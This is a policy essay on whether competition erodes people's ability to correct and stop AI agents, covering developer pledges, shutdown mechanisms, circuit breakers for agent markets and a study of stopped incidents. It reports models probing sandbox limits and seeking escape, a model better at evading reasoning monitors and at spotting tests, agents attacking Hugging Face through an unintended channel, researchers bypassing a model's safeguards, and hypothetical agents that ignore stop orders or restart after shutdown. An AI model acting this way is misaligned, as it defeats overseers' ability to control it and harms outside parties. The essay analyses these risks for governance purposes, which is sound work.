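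*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends the argument from companies to governments and culture. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, that need shrinks, and so does people's influence. A government or company that refuses to replace people falls behind those that replace them.

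One reply is that people would still have votes and shares, and could ask AI advisers how to defend them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because votes and shares have force only while institutions honor them. Nobody has observed the whole process, so it remains a forecast. The lack of urgency would give people decades to respond, but no single step would look important enough to resist.

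A restaurant owner who insists on approving her agent's offers can lose customers within seconds, as in the simulated market where agents took the first proposal. An AI developer loses its position over months, and a society loses influence over decades. All three deadlines depend on what others do, but only the first leaves too little time for a person to think.

### From a promise to pause to a proposal to pace

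Anthropic's promises show how competition affects a company's advance commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing more dangerous models, once included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

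Since leading developers are rarely more than a few months apart, that condition could excuse Anthropic from pausing most of the time. Yet the company slowed down repeatedly over the next ten months. It was apparently willing to accept particular delays, but not to promise a delay of unknown length regardless of what its rivals did.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps for dealing with the rivals directly. Amodei considered this urgent because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement) and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do.

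1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second would be a common rule, like the one stock exchanges could use to end speed races. Amodei argued that developers under such a rule could take time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He acknowledged that competitors who agree to slow down may face legal obstacles and would need government support.

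Rivals responded more favorably than governments did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk endorsed the call but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China.

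*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls for legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later models. Anthropic, Amodei's company, adopted a 14-day wait on its own, with an exemption for safety work. The difference between the wait he wants for all developers and the one his company adopted alone is a rough measure of competitive pressure.

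A short wait has a small effect because the developer keeps using its previous model. If a new model would make research 20 percent faster, the developer would lose about 3 days' work by waiting 14 days, and 12 to 18 days' work by waiting 60 to 90. The wait also gives people time to study the model before it helps to build the next one, though two weeks isn't much time for that.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and some critical level of ability. Waiting 14 days at each generation would total 12 weeks, and waiting 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Häggström wants developers to stop altogether, which Amodei considers "infeasible and undesirable", partly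 because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

Other critics object to who would write and apply the rules. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety work and work on new capabilities. Brivael Le Pogam, who cofounded an AI video company, complains in the Freedom Bunker article that the plan would let established developers write the rules for everyone else. Outside evaluators could answer the first complaint if they had enough access, but developers are already giving them less than promised, partly to protect trade secrets, according to thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

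### Which part of correctability is under pressure

The pressure has clearly affected per-action approval, even while developers were slowing their training. Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code the same summer it paused its riskier training environments. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2, published after both of its pauses, suggests instructing the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working. The model should ask when the task changes a great deal, something blocks it, or the decision belongs to the user, and before any irreversible action. These rules are sensible, and they leave most actions without a person's approval.

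At least on paper, people gained more power to interrupt AI systems in 2026. OpenAI's August post describes a monitoring system for models in training that have access to tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it writes and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

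The system may not have worked as intended. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, so with another 30 minutes for the teams, a run should stop within about an hour. California's untested complaint alleges that the run of September 20, a month after the post, continued for two hours. OpenAI said in October that it had since improved its shutdown systems. Even if the allegation is true, OpenAI failed to build a good enough shutdown system and then worked on it, which is different from removing one to sell more.

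There is little direct evidence that any developer has knowingly given up the power to interrupt, or corrigibility, for sales or performance, though such a decision might leave few public traces. In the clearest public case where performance and obedience conflicted, the developer chose obedience and shelved GPT-6.1.

The more worrying evidence is of side effects that nobody chose. In July, OpenAI described a new model that could pursue a goal for a long time through repeated attempts. When OpenAI's earlier models reached the limits of their sandbox, they stopped and went back to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes looked for a way out of the sandbox.

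Training could make a model less correctable even if no one intends it. A model rewarded for finishing tasks learns to get around obstacles such as a missing file or a failed test. A sandbox restriction is also an obstacle, and so, in principle, is a person who wants the model to stop. Developers want the persistence, so they have to train separately for the cases where the model should not persist. OpenAI says it does this, for example by training models to be honest about their actions and discouraging them from exploiting weaknesses in oversight.

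The results so far are mixed. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra was in some tests better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. thezvi infers that similar scores on alignment tests may therefore hide a decline, since a model that recognizes a test can behave better during it. That is plausible but hard to check. Evading a monitor when testers ask for it demonstrates an ability, but it doesn't show that the model wants to escape oversight.

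### Whether obedient agents sell better

If customers prefer agents they can control, competition should push developers toward corrigibility. This argument has some support. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 partly by saying that its documents follow the user's directions more closely. Amodei believes in a "Race to the Top", in which good practices spread because they attract people. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei has an interest in making this claim, and his anecdote is mainly about hiring, but the mechanism is believable.

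Customers can judge only what they notice, however. Suppose a developer has two versions of an agent, one that finishes 90 percent of long tasks and another that finishes 94 percent but ignores one stop instruction in 500. A company that assigns 100 long tasks a week will get about four more finished in the first week with the second version. If it tells the agent to stop twice a week, it will encounter the fault about once in five years. The second version would get better reviews and sell better long before many customers had a reason to regret choosing it.

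Obeying a customer's orders also differs from accepting correction. A manager who wants a migration done by morning may be pleased with an agent that restarts itself after someone shuts down the server at midnight, even though that person may have had a good reason. A customer may likewise want an agent that obeys its user but ignores the developer's attempts to change it.

Some of the harm falls on people who didn't buy the agents. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity linked to its agents. Those organizations had good reason to want agents that stop at a boundary, but the price another company pays for an agent doesn't reflect that. Lawsuits and regulation can make developers pay for more of the harm, as California is trying to do.

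Customers have the least influence over the agents that developers use themselves. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A developer that kept such agents out of its research, or stopped them often, would give up much of that gain, and no customer would see that it had done so.

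## Whether that pressure is harder to contain for general-purpose agents

A trading firm can't choose to skip the checks on its orders, because American law requires its broker to run them, but a software company that wants its coding agent to stop asking for approval only has to change a setting. To contain the pressure toward less correctable AI, someone would have to keep companies from giving up controls that other people depend on, and limit the damage when companies do so anyway.

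The case that this is harder for general-purpose agents has five parts.

- An agent acts through many channels, so there is no single gateway where someone could check or stop everything it does.
- People have no agreed quantity to cap, as they have with money in trading.
- No one regulator is responsible for agents.
- Companies extend their use of agents in small steps, and no single step looks like the moment to intervene.
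- Much of the harm is slow, so it doesn't prompt reform the way a crash does.

### Where someone could stop an agent

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, distinguishes four kinds of interruption. An escalator has a stop button that anyone may press, usually safely. A chemical plant has to be shut down in a set order by trained operators, because an abrupt stop can itself start a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. On a railway, stopping one train affects the trains behind it, and passengers, drivers and controllers have to coordinate. Agentic AI can combine all these difficulties, and a capable agent may also work around the attempt to stop it.

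Even an escalator's stop button is useless if nobody presses it. In February 2026, a man got caught at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people of the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

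An agent has several places where someone could stop it, and different organizations control them. The language model only produces text, such as a request to send an email. An ordinary program reads that text and carries out the request, often on another company's computers. Perez lists six places where someone could stop such an agent.

| Where to halt | Who usually controls it | Why the halt may be incomplete |
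|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | The program may still carry out earlier instructions |
| Connections to tools | Company using the agent | The program may try another tool or route |
| The program's server | That company or its cloud provider | Someone can restart the program elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The program keeps running, with requests already sent |
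| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls cover buying chips, not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data center | The cut may destroy the records of what happened |

None of these halts takes back an email or a payment that the agent has already sent.

An agent is usually easier for its owner to stop than the list makes it seem. The software company controls its coding agent's access to the billing system, and if the company revokes that access, the agent can no longer change anything there, whatever the model writes. Perez likewise argues that the program is conventional software and that conventional measures will stop it.

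Outsiders are in a worse position because they may control none of the six places and may not know whose agent they are dealing with. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company didn't know whose they were.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

However, agents that use the most capable commercial models all depend on servers that the models' providers control or can cut off. In June 2026, the US government tested how well this dependence works as a choke point.

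On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 the company received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those it employs. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department.

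The order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. It did not need customers' cooperation to recall a model that, by its own account, it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

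On June 26, the US government let Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to selected American organizations, reportedly around 100, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fable 5 returned for everyone on July 1 with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time.

Anthropic could therefore stop the models selectively only where it had the information to do so. It knew which organizations were its Mythos customers, and its classifiers could examine each request, but it didn't know its users' nationalities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now need controls that check nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Restricting access selectively is also easier before a model is widely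 available. The government asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Stopping a model for everyone also cuts off customers who aren't misusing it. Suppose 50 of a provider's million business customers are misusing a model. If the provider can identify them, it can cut off only those 50. If it can't, all million lose access, so an authority will either hesitate until the danger is very large or order the stop on weak evidence. Anthropic complained that the government acted on weak evidence. Outsiders can't easily judge the complaint, because the government disclosed no specific national-security finding.

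The withdrawal also removed only two models, and others had the ability that had worried the government. Anthropic later found that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Either way, the order didn't cover Anthropic's other models, so a customer whose agent ran on Fable 5 could have switched it to another model that evening.

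A commercial model has a choke point because its provider can withdraw it from all customers at once. Withdrawal leaves the customers' programs, permissions and unfinished jobs in place, so the claim that there is no choke point is mostly right about the agents that people build with the model.

Providers could also use their position to protect people's ability to correct agents, for example by requiring a person's approval before any irreversible action in their own products. But they are under the same pressure as their customers, and Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Brokers also compete for customers and might well loosen their checks if the law let them. The gateway contains the pressure in trading partly because the law binds whoever runs it, and lawmakers could write a similar rule for AI providers.

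### Models that no provider can recall

A provider can't withdraw an open-weight model. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has downloaded them can run the model without contacting the provider. If 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99.9 percent of them delete it after a recall, ten people still have copies and can make more.

Authorities have trouble confirming that even one company has deleted a model. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo app, to delete the algorithms it had developed using its users' face data. The commission relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied. Perez points out that an outsider can't easily verify such a deletion, since weights are quick to copy and further training can make a derived model hard to recognize.

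Whoever runs an open-weight model, rather than its developer, has the power to interrupt it, and no order to the developer can take the model away. Hugging Face benefited from this when it used an open-weight model to investigate the July attack. But someone with bad intentions has the same freedom, and can also retrain the model to remove any tendency to refuse requests or accept correction.

Other choke points remain. The largest models need many expensive processors, so most users have to rent a server or go through a company that does, and the server's owner can cut them off. Even an agent on a private computer needs accounts and passwords to act on other people's systems, and the owners of those systems can revoke them. Researchers have also proposed chips that work only while their owner holds a periodically renewed license. Such chips could limit even copied models, but they would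 give whoever issues the licenses great power over ordinary computing.

None of the 40 laws, standards and company policies that Perez examined covers the servers, the processors or the power supply, and none is addressed to the websites where people download models. A rule for those websites could slow the spread of a dangerous model in its first hours, but it wouldn't affect the copies people already had.

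### Circuit breakers for markets of agents

When the concern is one trading firm's losses, the natural limit is a cap on the amount it can lose. But the exchange software that paused trading in the Flash Crash responded to the risk of an excessive price move, without measuring harm. So even if nobody can put a number on the harm an agent might do, the agent could still be paused, because a pause requires only a sign that something abnormal is happening.

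Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose such pauses for AI agents in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They think artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents that delegate work to one another, with no single agent that capable alone.

They want such agents to deal with one another inside controlled markets that connect to the outside world only through monitored channels. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner. Automatic circuit breakers would respond to warning signs in steps. They might raise fees or limit requests for a few very active agents, and in the worst case they would pause all non-essential activity. The market would return to full operation only after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

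The proposal names several possible triggers. Each could have dangerous or harmless causes, and the examples here are invented.

| Trigger | Dangerous cause | Harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Transactions between agents rise suddenly | Agents sell because other agents are selling | Concert tickets go on sale |
| One group of agents takes an unusual share of resources | The group is buying computing power to make more agents | A retailer is preparing for Christmas |
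| Agents create new tools unusually fast | They are looking for ways around a restriction | A popular service has changed its interface |

Suppose agents in a market usually make 10,000 transactions a minute, and the breaker trips at five times the previous month's average. A ticket sale that brings 60,000 transactions a minute would trip it and could delay a hospital's order for gloves. The market could exempt essential orders, but every company would then want its own orders to count as essential.

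The same breaker would miss an agent that sends one customer's file to a stranger every day. It would also miss gradual growth. If transactions increase by 10 percent a month, they grow nearly tenfold in two years without any month coming close to five times the one before. A fixed threshold would catch that growth, but it would also trip if the market had just become more popular.

So circuit breakers suit fast chain reactions, such as the crash in Wang and Saxena's simulated market. These also leave people the least time to act.

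Tomašev and colleagues argue that a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful system, because overseers can watch what agents send each other but can't easily follow one system's internal reasoning. This applies only to messages overseers can see. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated from one another, but according to Perez they communicated through a store of software components that they were only meant to read.

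Markets for agents also have to compete for users. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that safety checks can make agents slower and more expensive, which would put safer agents at a disadvantage, and they suggest certificates that would let safe agents charge more. But suppose one market has circuit breakers and a 2 percent fee, and another has no breakers and a 1 percent fee. Many companies would choose the second until something went wrong. An exchange doesn't face this competition if it is the only place to trade a contract, but a market for agents would, unless the law or its customers required agents to use markets with breakers.

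### Who could order a pause

Someone also needs the authority to pause other people's agents. Tomašev and colleagues envisage automatic triggers and trained human overseers with the power to intervene. Whether anyone can grant that power depends on where the agents operate.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework that sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. Australia's industry department commissioned it from the Gradient Institute, a research organization.

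- **One organization governs every agent.** A software company with 20 coding agents can stop them all, if it has built the means to do so.
- **Several organizations share an environment under agreed rules.** In an online marketplace, a restaurant can withdraw its own agent, but only the operator can pause everyone's offers, and only if the rules allow it.
- **Agents meet on the open internet, with no central authority.** A company can stop its own agents and block messages from others, but it can't stop an agent that belongs to a stranger.

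Circuit breakers fit the shared marketplace best. A single company can install them without anyone else's agreement, but no one can install one for everybody on the open internet.

Companies can choose which of these settings their agents work in, which weakens the case that agents are hard to contain. A company whose agents deal only with its own systems can stop all of them. It loses some of that control if it lets an invoice-checking agent email suppliers, because a supplier's agent may act on a mistaken message before anyone stops it. Reid and colleagues want organizations to recognize the limits of what they can control. Their report describes risks that nobody is currently in a position to handle, but makes no policy recommendations for them.

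The law could fill some of these gaps but has barely begun to do so. Perez found binding requirements to stop an AI system or service in only 7 of the 40 laws, standards and policies, and only 3 of those apply to a system while it is running.

- The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar. The organization using the system must suspend it if there is reason to think it poses a risk. No public authority may press the button, although authorities can force a system off the market, and the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model.
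- A South Korean law lets the head of a central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies.
- Vietnam's AI law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and lets the authorities require a suspension too.

The figure of 7 in 40 makes the law look weaker than it is. The 40 include voluntary standards and companies' own policies, and 13 are American state laws about companion chatbots, which mostly address one problem. Perez also left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, though regulators have used such laws to stop automated systems. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after its flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes, and California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars in 2021. The order against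 Fable 5 was an export control rather than an AI law.

Agents may therefore not need a common regulator as long as they work in fields that already have their own, such as stock trading. But in general office work, no agency has to approve a software company's decision to let an agent delete database tables overnight, and none would know about it until someone reported the damage.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. According to Perez, it is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system. But the bill doesn't cover the servers on which an agent's program runs, so the program could keep running after the model is shut down.

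### What stopped harmful AI systems in the past

Perez also used the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses, to study how often anyone has stopped a harmful AI system. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents using the same written rules. For each incident, they recorded what had stopped the system, if anything. If nothing had, they recorded whether someone could have stopped it and what was missing. After Perez removed cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

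In 972 of these, or about 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. Of the 241 stops, 209 came from institutions (companies, government agencies, courts and infrastructure providers) and 32 from automatic cutoffs.

A stop counted only if it interrupted the harm, so withdrawing a system afterward didn't count. For example, a shopping mall took its security robots off patrol within days after one ran into a small child, but the incident is still among the 80 percent. The figure therefore doesn't mean that four out of five harmful systems kept operating indefinitely.

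Perez classified none of the 972 incidents as impossible to stop. In 340, someone had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had put it in place. Legal authority was missing in 506 of those and technology in 126.

The pattern was different for agentic systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision. In 30 of the 35 cases where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was technology. Of those 30 cases, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots and only 6 involved software agents. The cases appear to support the claim that agents are harder to contain, but 6 is far too few to draw a conclusion about the agents that companies now use.

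Other figures in the study point the opposite way. Someone stopped the system in 32 percent of the 120 agentic incidents, compared with 18 percent of the incidents involving non-agentic tools. Perez's totals also imply that in 47 of the 82 agentic incidents that nobody stopped, people had a way to stop the system but didn't use it. This suggests that training, clear responsibility and someone on duty at night could contain much of the harm without any new technology.

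The study has several weaknesses, most of which Perez acknowledges.

- The database contains only reported incidents. If someone stops a system before it does harm, the case is less likely to appear there, so the true share of stops is probably higher.
- Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of cases, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent. He rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they agreed and changed 5.
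- The models were less consistent in judging how autonomous a system was, so the comparisons between agentic and other systems are among the least certain results.
- Perez's rules treated deepfakes as a failure of law, even though no technology can reliably screen for them in advance. Someone who saw them as a technical failure would move many cases from one group to the other.

The data also end in May 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They contain little evidence about agents that coordinate with one another or resist being stopped. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that seemed to resist, and one of those was a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer.

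### Small steps, slow harms and abandoned agents

People can use a stop only if they notice that something is wrong. A company that gives its agent one new tool each month may never face a decision that looks important enough to prompt a review of the whole arrangement. After three years the agent has 36 new tools, though nobody has decided that it should have all of them.

Software can detect some changes that people overlook. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor caught about 95 percent of agents' violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. But those violations developed during a task, whereas a company's use of agents changes over months. To catch that slower change, the company could require a full review after every fifth new permission, much as the Pentagon's directive requires a new review when a weapon's use changes. In most companies, though, nobody outside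 would notice if a busy manager ignored the rule.

Slow harm can also continue after people have noticed it. Courts in several American states used a program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants would commit further crimes. Researchers and journalists documented its inaccuracy and racial bias, and defendants challenged it, but the courts that heard the challenges didn't stop its use. Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to keep using it in sentencing, with warnings about its limits.

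Slow harm sometimes leads to change. The Australian government used an automated system to claim that welfare recipients owed it money. The government eventually stopped raising debts this way, and in 2019 a court set aside one of the debts. But someone who receives a bill knows there is something to dispute, unlike an applicant whom a biased hiring agent ranks slightly too low.

Agents can also fail as suddenly as markets do. The attack on Hugging Face took days and prompted changes at OpenAI within weeks. The comparison with crashes therefore shows only that someone has to look for the slow harms. Perez finds existing law weakest against small harms that have not yet accumulated and against catastrophes that happen too fast for a court or agency to gather evidence.

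Some agents may do harm because nobody remembers they are running. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, has warned that agents could end up like space junk unless a framework settles "under what authority to turn them off". Perez cites the warning and argues that the law hasn't settled the question.

Suppose the owner of a small shop sets up an agent to find customers and email them offers, then closes the shop and forgets about the agent. If it costs $5 a month and draws on an account with $600 in it, it can keep sending offers for ten years. The people who receive them can block the address but can't stop the agent. The cloud company hosting the agent could stop it, but has no sign that anything is wrong because the bills are paid on time.

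Most abandoned agents would probably stop much sooner, when a credit card expires or a website changes its login page. An agent that earns money might keep running, because it could pay its own bills. The identity system that Tomašev and colleagues propose would help the cloud company find the owner, if the owner were still alive or in business.

A simpler remedy would be to make permission expire. If an agent's access ended every 30 days unless a person renewed it, an abandoned agent could run for at most a month, even if nobody found it. But each renewal would be another approval request, and people who run hundreds of agents might renew them all without looking, or have another agent do it.
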